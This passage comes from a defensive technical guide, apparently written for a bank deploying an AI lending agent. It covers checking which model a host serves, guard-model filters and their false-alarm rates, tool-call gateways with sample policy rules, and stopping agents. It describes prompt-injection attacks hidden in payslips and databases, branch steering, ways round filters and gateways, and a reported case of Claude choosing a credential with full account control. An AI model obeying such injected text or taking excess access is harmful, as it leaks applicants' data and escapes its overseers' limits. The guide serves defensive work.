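Neither test reliably caught 8-bit compression, but larger changes were easier to detect. When the researchers added a hidden instruction meant to switch off a model's safeguards, the rank-based test had an average detection rate between 86% and 90%.

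They also tested live services, where Llama 3.2 3B differed from the local copy in 96% of trials at the company Nebius and 99% at Novita. When they ran the same model on a different Nvidia chip in their own laboratory, the test detected a difference in only 9% of trials, so the chip alone doesn't explain the results. The results still don't show that either company swapped the model, because serving software can also change the output.

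MMD flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. The gap came mostly from a single space that the service was leaving out at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD rate fell to 21%.

### What the answers are compared with

Each of these tests needs a reference sample of answers that the tester knows came from the named model. For an open-weight model, anyone with the right hardware can download the weights and generate the sample. A bank that rents Llama through a reseller can therefore check whether the reseller's answers match those of the published model.

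With a closed model, the bank has no copy to run. It can save a few thousand answers at the start and compare later answers with them, which will show whether the service has changed. But the comparison can't show which model produced the saved answers. If the host was already serving a compressed model on the first day, every later test will match that baseline.

A bank that rents a model through a cloud or reseller can get a somewhat better reference for comparison by also buying the model directly from the provider and sending both services the same prompts. If the answers differ, the bank can ask both companies to explain. If they match, the bank has evidence that the cloud or reseller is supplying what the provider sells under that name, but it still has to trust the provider about what that is.

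Even when a change is clear, the bank can't tell from the change alone what caused it. The provider may have updated the model, the host may have installed new software, or someone may have substituted a cheaper model. The bank's best next step is to ask, and a contract clause on version changes gives it the right to an answer.

The settings have to match as well. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and testers often lower it so that answers vary less. AWS requires Bedrock customers to leave Fable 5's temperature at 1.0. The same model may therefore write different drafts from the same loan file, so the bank needs several answers per file to make a comparison.

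A provider able to recognise test prompts can defeat all of these tests.

### Marking the reasoning summary

If the provider cooperates, a much smaller sample can be enough. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented SumMark, which puts a hidden statistical mark, or watermark, in the reasoning summary. An auditor secretly assigns each model about 30% of the vocabulary. A small add-on to the model makes it favour those words when it writes summaries. To check a summary, the auditor counts the assigned words and compares the count with what the named model normally produces:

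$$Z_m(s)=\frac{C_m(s)-\mu_m(T)}{\sigma_m(T)}$$

$C_m(s)$ is the number of assigned words in summary $s$, and $\mu_m(T)$ and $\sigma_m(T)$ are the average and standard deviation of that number for genuine summaries of the same length $T$. A score below the auditor's threshold suggests that another model wrote the summary.

The researchers tested seven substitutions among four small open-weight models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. They set the threshold so that 1% of genuine summaries would fail. On average, the test caught 99.9% of substituted summaries on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. The lowest detection rate for any substitution was 87.4%. Each decision used a single summary, whereas the bank's accuracy test needed over a thousand loan files.

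The test caught between 92% and nearly 100% of summaries from compressed 8-bit versions of three of the four models. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it caught 45% on general questions and 4% on programming. Translating summaries through a second language also weakened the mark, and the average detection rate on mathematics fell to 79%. In the worst case, 63% of forged summaries passed as genuine.

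A customer cannot set this up alone, because the auditor needs access to the genuine models beforehand and the provider has to run the add-on. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on a commercial closed model. It also covers only the summary, not the loan decision.

### Attestation from protected hardware

An attestation can tie an answer to a particular set of weights without relying on the style of the text. It uses an enclave, a part of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can extend this protection to the graphics processors that run large models. For a loan application, the check could work like this:

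1. The host loads the serving software and the model's weights into the enclave.
2. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of each. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprints, along with a random number that the bank has just sent, using a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old statement.
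4. The bank checks the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects.
5. The bank sends the application over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, so the answer comes from the software and weights it has just checked.

The bank has to know what fingerprint to expect. For an open-weight model, it can compute one from the published files. For a closed model, the provider would have to publish one, or an auditor who had examined the weights could certify it. The bank could then confirm that the audited model drafted its decisions, without seeing the model's weights. It would be trusting the chip manufacturer and the auditor. The encrypted reasoning blocks that Anthropic and Google already return can't be used for this, because only the provider can check them.

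Cai and colleagues measured the cost of running a model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without enclave | With enclave | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% slower |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% slower |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

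Commercial services handle many requests at once and charge by the token, so the 3% figure is probably the most relevant to their costs. The largest models run across many chips, a setup this experiment didn't cover.

Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS as it stood in May 2026 and found that none of them let customers of their model services verify that an answer came from an enclave. Google already sells protected virtual machines and an attestation service, and AWS sells enclaves for ordinary processors. Ansari expects that the model services could offer this verification within two to three years, and attributes the delay to product decisions, since the technology exists. Until then, a bank that wants attestation would have to run an open-weight model on protected machines it rents itself.

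### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer would not need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each request, the provider runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights, applied to this input, produce this output. The customer then runs a program that checks the proof against the commitment, input and output. If the provider had used different weights, it could not in practice produce a proof that passes. Unlike the statistical tests, this would confirm that the committed model handled a single loan application.

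For the largest models, Ansari estimates that producing the proof adds orders of magnitude more time and computation than would be commercially viable. Researchers have demonstrated the method on small models, and some are trying to reduce the overhead by proving only selected parts of the computation or by combining proofs with enclaves. None of the four companies in Ansari's survey offers the method.

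Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs identify the weights that ran, but they do not show that the model is safe. If the provider's original model misread payslips or treated applicants from one neighbourhood worse than others, a valid proof would confirm only that this was the model the bank had paid for.

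## Filtering text before and after the model

Even if the bank could prove which model drafted a refusal, the draft might contain another applicant's salary or a promise the bank can't keep. The bank can catch some of these errors by running a text filter at its own gateway, to check a prompt before it reaches the model or an answer before anyone acts on it.

### How a filter decides

The simplest filters use written rules. For example, a rule could flag 16-digit numbers that satisfy the payment card checksum. Rules are fast, and anyone can work out afterwards why one fired. However, a customer who writes the digits as words will get past the card number rule.

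A small classifier learns from labelled examples. For example, *CREST* (2025) takes XLM-R, an existing multilingual language model, adds a final layer with two outputs, safe and unsafe, and trains the model on labelled texts.

A deployer can also use a second language model as the filter. Models built for this are called guard models. Llama Guard 3, for instance, reads a prompt or an answer and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" along with any categories the text violates, according to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026). The probability a guard model assigns to the word "unsafe" can serve as a score. If the ready-made categories don't include something the bank cares about, such as tax advice, the bank can write its own policy and have a general-purpose model apply it.

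The bank then has to choose an action for each score. If scores run from 0 to 1, it might pass text that scores below 0.3, block text that scores above 0.9 and refer the rest to an employee. The filter could also edit the text, for example by replacing an account number with a placeholder before the prompt leaves the bank and restoring the number in the answer.

A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. *ExpGuard* (2026) shows how steep this trade-off can be in specialised subjects. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, one version of the guard model Aegis caught between 18% and 53% of harmful ones, depending on the category. When 5% of harmless texts were flagged, it caught between 54% and 78%.

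### Why most alarms are false

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose a deployer handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. In general, the share is

$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

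where $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate. If 1 request in 10 were harmful, the same filter's alarms would be right 91% of the time.

If an employee spent two minutes on each of the 10,890 alarms, the review would take 363 hours. A second filter that reads only the flagged requests can shorten it. It can be slower and more expensive than the first, since it handles about 1% of the traffic. Suppose it recognises 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones:

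| Filters | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| With a second filter that wrongly confirms 5% | 810 | About 500 | 62% |
| With a second filter that wrongly confirms 50% | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |

With the better second filter, the review takes about 44 hours. The price is that 190 harmful requests now get through instead of 100.

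The last row shows what can happen if both filters make the same mistakes. In a stress test in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), three guard models, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite, were more likely to flag harmless prompts that contained more words typical of attacks. If the bank used WildGuard first and Granite second, both might flag a fraud investigator's harmless question about "bypassing" a check. A second filter of a different kind, such as a general-purpose model that reads the bank's own policy, would probably share fewer of the first one's errors.

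False alarms also add up across repeated checks. The loan agent makes at least two requests per application, so a filter on every prompt and every answer runs at least four times. If each check has a 1% false alarm rate and the errors are independent, four checks will flag about 3.9% of harmless applications at least once. That would delay decisions for nearly 800 of the bank's 20,000 applicants a month.

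### How guard models compare

*Safety-Flag* (2026) compares several guard models on the same texts. The last column below applies its error rates to the example of 1,000 harmful requests in a million:

| Filter | False alarms | Harmful texts missed | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 1.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 1.3% |
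| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.4% |
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.2% |

These filters would probably raise false alarms less often on ordinary loan applications than on safety benchmarks, where the harmless texts often resemble harmful ones. But none of them comes close to the 1% in the example, and a bank that blocked every request WildGuard flagged would stop a lot of legitimate work.

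The same filter can behave in opposite ways on different tests, so a bank can't choose one from a single published ranking. ShieldGemma rarely raised an alarm in *Safety-Flag* and missed half of the harmful texts. In *TRACE* (2026), which tests 18 guard models on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, the ShieldGemma models had much higher recall than precision, meaning they caught a large share of the harmful texts but many of their alarms were false.

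Performance also varies by type of harm. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, detected 93% of the harmful texts about privacy and 99% of those about cyberattacks. Llama Guard 4 detected 69% and 86%, and OpenAI's omni-moderation detected 46% and 90%. A bank that chose omni-moderation for its results on cyberattacks would have a weak filter for personal data. These rates don't account for false alarms, so a filter that flagged every text would score 100%.

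Small and large filters differ more in speed than in accuracy. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a small classifier took 0.019 seconds per request, while WildGuard, a larger model, took 0.744. On one set of prompts, the classifier scored 80.2 and WildGuard 81.5 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The larger models led by more on answers and on text in several languages.

Filters often work less well in languages with little training data. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests guard models on policies and conversations in African languages, with an English version for comparison. Every model family scored highest in English, where the best reached an F1 of 98.56, and did worse in languages with little training data. *CREST* partly addresses this by grouping 100 languages by similarity and training a classifier on 13 widely used ones, so that it can apply what it learned to the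 rest. If the bank receives documents in a language it has never tested its filter on, it should send them to an employee who reads that language.

The bank can get more relevant figures from its own files. It could run the filter on 1,000 harmless loan applications and a few hundred copies to which staff have added hidden instructions or other people's data. If the filter flags 10 of the harmless files, its actual false alarm rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. The bank should repeat this test whenever the filter or its threshold changes.

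### Where to put the filter

Only a filter on the prompt, not one on the response, can keep data from leaving the bank. It can also stop hidden instructions in a payslip before the model reads them, and the bank pays nothing for a blocked request. An agent needs this check every time it calls the model, including when it sends tool results.

A filter on the answer can catch errors that nothing in the prompt would reveal, such as a debt the model invents or an interest rate it promises in response to an ordinary loan application. The filter can compare the draft with the loan file, for example by checking that every sum in the refusal also appears in the documents. It can't undo anything the agent has already done with a tool, such as ordering a credit report, so the bank also needs limits on the tools themselves.

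Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter can either hold the answer back until it has checked all of it, which makes the customer wait, or check it in pieces, with less context for each decision. Checking a 350-token answer every 25 tokens takes 14 checks. At the speeds in *GLiNER Guard*, these would take about 0.3 seconds in total with the small classifier and more than 10 seconds with WildGuard. When the filter checks in pieces, the customer may already have read the beginning of a sentence that turns harmful only in its last words. The loan agent has no reader waiting, so the bank should check its drafts whole.

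The bank can also use a filter that the host supplies. *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks* (Levi, 2026) describes Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's Purview as filters that the customer configures and the platform runs. The bank then has no extra server to maintain, but the prompt leaves the bank before it is filtered, and the host may change the filter or withhold its scores. With its own filter, the bank can record every score, keep an old version for comparison and use the same settings after it switches clouds. Many deployers will want both, with their own filter for personal data and company policy and the host's for general harms such as violence.

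### What gets past a filter

A filter at the bank's gateway processes only the bank's traffic. An attacker could divide a task among accounts at twenty companies so that each company's filter receives a harmless fragment. Only the provider or host, which can monitor all its customers, could connect the fragments. A thief with the bank's credentials could also bypass the gateway by calling the host directly. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempted misuse involved business customers' stolen credentials, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

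The filter also has no access to the model's internal state. If an applicant's neighbourhood influenced a refusal but the draft mentions only debts, the filter has nothing to flag. A probe that reads the model's activations might detect that influence, but the bank doesn't receive the activations.

When Bedrock blocks text and returns a refusal, the bank's filter has no draft to score. A fall in the bank's alarms could therefore mean that fewer suspicious documents arrived, or that Bedrock had begun to block them first. The bank can tell which by counting refusals separately.

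Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects cannot catch everything.

### When staff use the provider's own app

If the bank's employees use Claude through Anthropic's own app, their prompts don't pass through a gateway the bank controls. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) describes a partial substitute, launched in beta on August 5 for Claude Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 5 list it among new Enterprise features, "several in beta", but don't specify which ones.

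The customer, or a security vendor it hires, runs a server that checks each prompt. When an employee sends a message, Anthropic holds it, forwards the conversation to that server and waits for an answer of "allow" or "deny". The server can't edit the prompt. By default, Anthropic also checks with the server before Claude uses tools, and one answer covers all the tool calls in a response. The hook applies to Claude Enterprise products such as the chat app and Claude Code, but not to Bedrock or to software built on Anthropic's programming interface, so it would not cover the loan agent.

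According to the documentation, also titled *Inference hooks*, the server receives the text of the conversation, tool calls and their results, and text extracted from attachments. Anthropic doesn't send system prompts, images, original files or Claude's hidden reasoning. If a loan officer uploads a photograph of a payslip, the server can detect the attachment but can't read the salary. The hook also doesn't check Claude's answer before the employee reads it. The server receives the answer only if the employee sends another message, as part of the conversation history.

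Anthropic markets the feature as data loss prevention, but the check happens on Anthropic's servers, after the data has left the bank. A denied message never reaches the model, but it stays in the stored conversation in the chat app. A bank that must keep certain data from reaching Anthropic needs a control on the employee's computer or network.

If the server gives no valid verdict in time, Anthropic either blocks the prompt or lets it through, depending on the customer's choice. The default is to let it through after five seconds, according to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the server and applies the same choice to every prompt the server would have inspected. A bank that chose to block would then be unable to use Claude until the server recovered or an administrator intervened.

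Long documents can cause a failure that the bank's staff would not notice. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* warns that nginx, a common web server, rejects requests above 1 MB by default, while a long conversation with attachments can approach 10 MB. Anthropic treats the rejection as a failure, so under the default setting the largest prompts would go to the model unchecked. The bank should raise the size limit and test it with a long file.

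**Who can verify that it ran.** Anthropic signs its requests to the server with a secret it shares with the customer, so the server can confirm that a request came from Anthropic. This is weak evidence for an outside auditor, because the customer holds the same secret and could have produced the signature itself. The signature also can't show that Anthropic forwarded every prompt.

Anthropic gives the customer an activity log that records denials, settings changes and shutdowns after repeated failures. Under the default setting, the log also records prompts that went through because the server gave no verdict. During a shutdown, it contains no entries for individual prompts. If Anthropic can't read its error counters, the status page shows zero failures, and Anthropic cautions that a healthy display doesn't prove the server is healthy.

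The bank can look for missing prompts by downloading its employees' chats through Anthropic's Compliance API, a service for audits, and comparing them with its server's log. Some differences will come from settings that let an administrator exempt certain roles or inspect only a percentage of requests. Anthropic supplies both the chats and the requests that the server logs, so the bank should also run its own test. Each morning, an employee with ordinary permissions could send a harmless phrase that the server is set to deny. If Claude answers it, the hook isn't working for that employee.

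## Limiting what an agent can do

A text filter estimates what a text means, and is sometimes wrong. The bank has firmer control over an agent's actions, because any action on the bank's systems needs the bank's credentials. If the gateway blocks the model's request for a payment or a credit report, the request isn't carried out, whether the model was right, mistaken or following instructions that an attacker hid in a payslip.

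In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios adapted from a study of live agents. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With a gateway between the models and their tools, no attack reached a tool. This was predictable, because the gateway's policy forbade the tools that the attacks needed. But the policy worked equally well for all 15 models, so a bank could keep the same protection when its provider changes the model. The gateway's check took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the models took more than a second to answer.

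### One tool call, step by step

So far, the lending agent can only order credit reports and draft decisions. Suppose the bank also lets it pay out loans that a loan officer has approved. An officer has approved $12,000 for application 4471, and the agent now has to send the money.

1. The model writes a request to pay $12,000 for application 4471 to the account ending 2210. No money has moved yet.
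2. The gateway checks the format. The tool must exist, the amount must be a positive number, and the request must contain no unexpected fields.
3. The gateway applies the bank's policy rules, which may refuse the call, allow it or require a person's approval.
4. The gateway obtains a credential that works only for application 4471 and expires after five minutes. It takes the application number from the bank's case system, because the model could have written another applicant's number.
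5. The amount is above $10,000, so a second loan officer has to approve the call.
6. A small program makes the payment in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can reach the payment system and nothing else.
7. The gateway logs the request, the rule it applied, the officer's name and the result.

For the third step, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking each call against the rules that forbid calls, then against the rules that allow them, and sending any call that neither covers to a person. The bank can decide which calls need a person by asking how much damage a wrong one would do and whether anyone could undo it.

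The officer's approval should cover only this exact call and be valid only once. If the agent changes the account number or retries after an error, it needs a new approval.

The gateway should run on a machine that the agent has no credentials for. In Kodathala's design, that machine holds both the rules and the keys to other systems, so a manipulated agent can't rewrite the rules or steal a key. Each log entry also contains a code computed from the previous entry, so if someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. Someone who controlled the whole database could still recompute every code. The bank can detect this only if it regularly stores the latest code elsewhere, for example with its auditor.

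### Two sample rules

The bank's rules for credit reports and payouts might look like this:

```
RULE credit report
WHEN the agent calls get_credit_report(file, person)
ALLOW IF  person is the applicant on this file
     AND  the applicant has agreed to a credit check
     AND  the file has no report from the last 30 days
OTHERWISE REFUSE

RULE payout
WHEN the agent calls pay_out(file, account, amount)
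ALLOW IF  a loan officer has approved this file
     AND  amount equals the approved amount
     AND  account matches the signed loan agreement
     AND  the file has no earlier payout
     AND  (amount is 10,000 or less
           OR a second officer approves this call)
OTHERWISE REFUSE
```

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| pay_out(4471, account ending 9031, 12000) | Refused | The signed agreement names the account ending 2210 |
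| pay_out(4471, account ending 2210, 12000) | Allowed | The second officer approved it and every other condition holds |

A hidden instruction in a payslip may have led the model to write the first call. The gateway blocks that call without needing to detect the instruction.

Both rules refuse a call unless certain facts hold. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) calls such a rule a precondition. The alternative is a prohibition, such as "refuse if the account is on the fraud list". If the fraud list fails to load, the prohibition lets the call through, whereas a precondition refuses the call when a fact it needs is missing. NOMOS also accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so a model can't satisfy a rule by writing that an officer has approved the loan.

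NOMOS uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules. Automatic checks found structural faults in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers.

Another faulty rule, for a telephone company, passed these checks. Yu and colleagues found the fault by replaying old conversations in which the agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. Before switching on a new rule, the bank can test it the same way on last month's gateway log.

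### What the protection costs

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings, including banking, and 35 attack goals. The attacks are hidden in data the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. A useful design stops the attacks and still lets the agent finish its ordinary tasks.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes it, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't use tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against a security policy before every tool call.

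In the bank's case, the first model would write the program for application 4471 before any model had read the payslip. The second model would then extract the salary. An instruction hidden in the payslip might make that model return a false salary, but could not add a payment to the program.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The drop depends on the model, and Yu and colleagues cite losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six configurations.

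Several later designs check each tool call instead, or combine such checks with advance planning:

| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo banking | 46.5%, 5.6% | 79.2%, 62.5% |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| aiAuthZ, AgentDojo banking | 0%, 0% | 100%, 80% |

The first two rows are comparable because Yu and colleagues ran Progent and their own NOMOS on the same model. The Progent paper reports better results with GPT-4o across all of AgentDojo, where attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and task completion fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%.

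Progent writes a new policy for each request. One request, to pay a bill "like last month", didn't name the recipient, so the policy couldn't exclude the attacker's account. NOMOS has a fixed rule that allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. This rule stopped the attacks, but in one task it also refused the legitimate payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. Kodathala's list of known payees also blocked a legitimate first payment, and it added no protection in that test because both models had resisted every attack without the gateway.

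Tracking the origin of data can reduce an agent's usefulness even more. *SPA* (2026) plans first and then checks whether untrusted data flows into sensitive tools. With planning alone, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. The data checks stopped those four but cut task completion from 53% to 29%, mostly because they rejected plans that passed a tool's output to a more sensitive tool. The lending agent has to pass data this way all the time because it bases its drafts on payslips and credit reports.

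Sandboxes involve a similar trade-off. In Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, a strict sandbox prevented all observable harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

### Guarantees that don't depend on the model

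If only the gateway can obtain the payment credential, a model can't make a payment that the gateway blocks, however capable or badly behaved the model is. A program in a sandbox without a network connection can't send data out unless the sandbox has a flaw. CaMeL guarantees that text in a document can't add a step to the agent's plan.

The rules themselves are not guaranteed to stop every attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested enforcement on the assumption that an attacker fully controlled the model. It inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Of 609 attacks, 18 succeeded, four of them because no rule prohibited a particular combination of actions.

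CaMeL's guarantee also leaves a gap called branch steering. Suppose the plan is to draft an approval if the payslip shows an income above $4,000 a month, and otherwise to refer the case. A forged payslip then triggers an approval without changing the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) demonstrates the same problem with fake on-screen buttons, which lead an agent down a dangerous path that its plan allows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes that trusted planning isn't enough.

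A guarantee for one agent may not extend to a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its instructions to the third, which emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

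The proposed remedy is to pass data between agents separately from instructions. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the separate channel. In another test, on multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points, and the separate channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

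### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A sequence of actions can do damage even when each action satisfies the rules. In one of NOMOS's tests, an attacker wanted $30,000 in three payments of $10,000. The gate blocked the payments to the attacker's account, but with a second model, the agent sent four $10,000 instalments to people the user had paid before. The rule allowed these instalments, although the user had only asked a question.

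An agent can also send the wrong data to an approved destination. Singh and Srinivasa let their sandboxed agent send reports to an approved service through a separate program. The reports arrived, but they included passwords and similar secrets that a hidden instruction had told the agent to add. A check for complete lines from the secret file missed cases where the agent sent only the secret value from a line. In a small follow-up, the program accepted only reports with the expected content, ignoring harmless differences in formatting. It delivered the two legitimate reports and stopped both attacks. The bank could restrict a credit bureau query to a name, address and date of birth, with no free-text field where the agent could put another applicant's data.

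A harmful sequence appears in the gateway's log as a series of allowed calls. To find one, the bank has to compare entries, for example by adding up each recipient's daily payments or looking for files that received two payouts.

The gateway can also track where data came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoices into a report and then asks to send the auditor that report. The paper's monitor records which files went into the report, so it can detect the violation. In tests with one of two models, the monitor reduced harmful actions from 43.3% to 5% of attacked runs, while completed ordinary runs fell from 104 to 100 out of 120.

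The monitor caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% without its record of those steps. When some events were missing from its data, its detection rate fell to 64%, and the agent completed only 77% of its ordinary tasks because the gate blocked anything it couldn't assess.

### Approvals given by habit

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

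Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these results to support making the classifier the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make the effect clear. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines more than trust.

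Better information helps people reject unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log. When the screen also linked the relevant earlier steps to the result, they approved 24.2%, although the difference from 32.5% could be due to chance. With that screen, they took 33 seconds per request, about twice as long as with the short description.

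At that speed, approving one request for each of the bank's 950 daily applications would take almost nine hours. If only one application in ten needed it, approval would take about 52 minutes. That is still 95 requests a day, so the bank should divide them among several officers.

An approval rate near 100% and two-second decisions are warning signs, but they don't prove that officers are careless. The bank can measure carelessness directly by occasionally inserting a fake payout with the wrong account number, which the gateway will refuse even if the officer approves it.

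### Credentials that allow too much

If the agent's software holds a credential for the whole loan database, the rule about application 4471 protects the other applicants only if every query goes through the gateway. Such credentials are easy to create by accident. Anthropic reports that an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier stopped it.

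Broad permissions also build up as people try to avoid interruptions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language, such as Python, and so in practice allowed almost any command.

An over-broad credential causes no errors in normal use. The bank can find one by comparing the permissions it grants with those the agent has used over the past three months. The bank can also have an employee bypass the gateway in a test system and use the agent's credential to open a file that the agent has no reason to read. If the file opens, only the gateway's rule keeps the agent from reading it.

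### Tools that bypass the gateway

The gateway can't refuse individual calls to hosted tools ("server tools" in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*). According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the response contains both the call and its result, so the tool has already run when the gateway receives the call.

The bank's present arrangement resembles Bedrock, which lacks these hosted tools, but they could become available if the bank switched services. Its gateway should therefore reject any outgoing request that enables a hosted tool the bank hasn't approved. If a response contains a tool result that has no matching entry in the gateway's log, a call bypassed the gateway.

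Tools on the bank's own machines can also bypass the gateway. Kodathala tested two agent programs that kept their built-in tools for files, commands and web access. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The bank can prevent this by disabling the built-in tools or by running the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway.

With a provider-run agent, the provider also operates the loop that calls the model and its tools. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes its version, Managed Agents. Under Anthropic's *Permission policies*, a customer can let a tool run automatically, require approval for each call or leave the decision to Anthropic's server. These controls don't apply to custom tools, which run in the customer's application. A bank using Managed Agents should make credit reports and payouts custom tools,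 so those calls still pass through its gateway.

### Bad judgement in the right format

A tool call can follow every rule and still carry out a bad decision. Suppose the agent files a refusal that gives two permitted reasons, correct figures and the right file number. If the applicant's neighbourhood influenced the decision, neither the gateway nor a text filter can detect it, and the log will show an ordinary permitted action.

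The bank could add a rule that sends every refusal to a loan officer, but an officer who reads the agent's reasons first may just agree with them. Officers could decide a random sample of applications before seeing the agent's draft. The bank could then check whether the agent refuses applicants from some neighbourhoods more often than the officers do. The officers may share the same bias, so the bank would also need the paired applications described earlier.

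### Stopping a running agent

An agent that runs in the bank's own software stops when the software stops sending requests to the model. The bank should also withdraw the agent's credentials and cut its network connection, in case another copy is still running. Some systems check only a credential's expiry time, so a withdrawn credential may keep working until it expires. Using credentials that expire after five minutes keeps this delay short.

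The bank can't stop a provider-run agent this directly. Anthropic's *Session event stream* lists an "interrupt" message that stops the agent mid-task, but Anthropic's servers have to act on it. Customers can't delete a running session, so they have to send the interrupt and wait until the session is idle. If the bank chose a self-hosted sandbox, an option in Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, it could at least shut down the machine that runs the tools.

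| What has to stop | Agent in the bank's software | Agent run by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| New requests to the model | Bank | Provider, when the bank sends an interrupt |
| Access to the bank's systems | Bank | Bank |
| Tools in the sandbox | Bank | Provider, unless the bank hosts the sandbox |
| Hosted web search or code | Provider or host | Provider |
| The model, for all customers | Provider or host | Provider |

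The provider or host can also suspend the bank's account, which stops every agent that depends on it.

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. Over an eight-hour day, the bank's agent handles about two applications a minute, so a ten-minute delay in stopping it affects about 20 applicants. Some may have a credit check on their file but no draft decision, and an employee has to finish those cases. The bank should rehearse a stop on a test system and measure the time between the order to stop and the last tool call that goes through.

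## Monitoring by the model provider and the cloud host

The bank can stop its own agent, but it can't see what other customers do with the same model. The company that runs the model can, because every customer's requests pass through its servers. It can compare traffic across accounts and over time, choose who may use its strongest models, and suspend a customer whose requests look dangerous.

### Patterns across many requests

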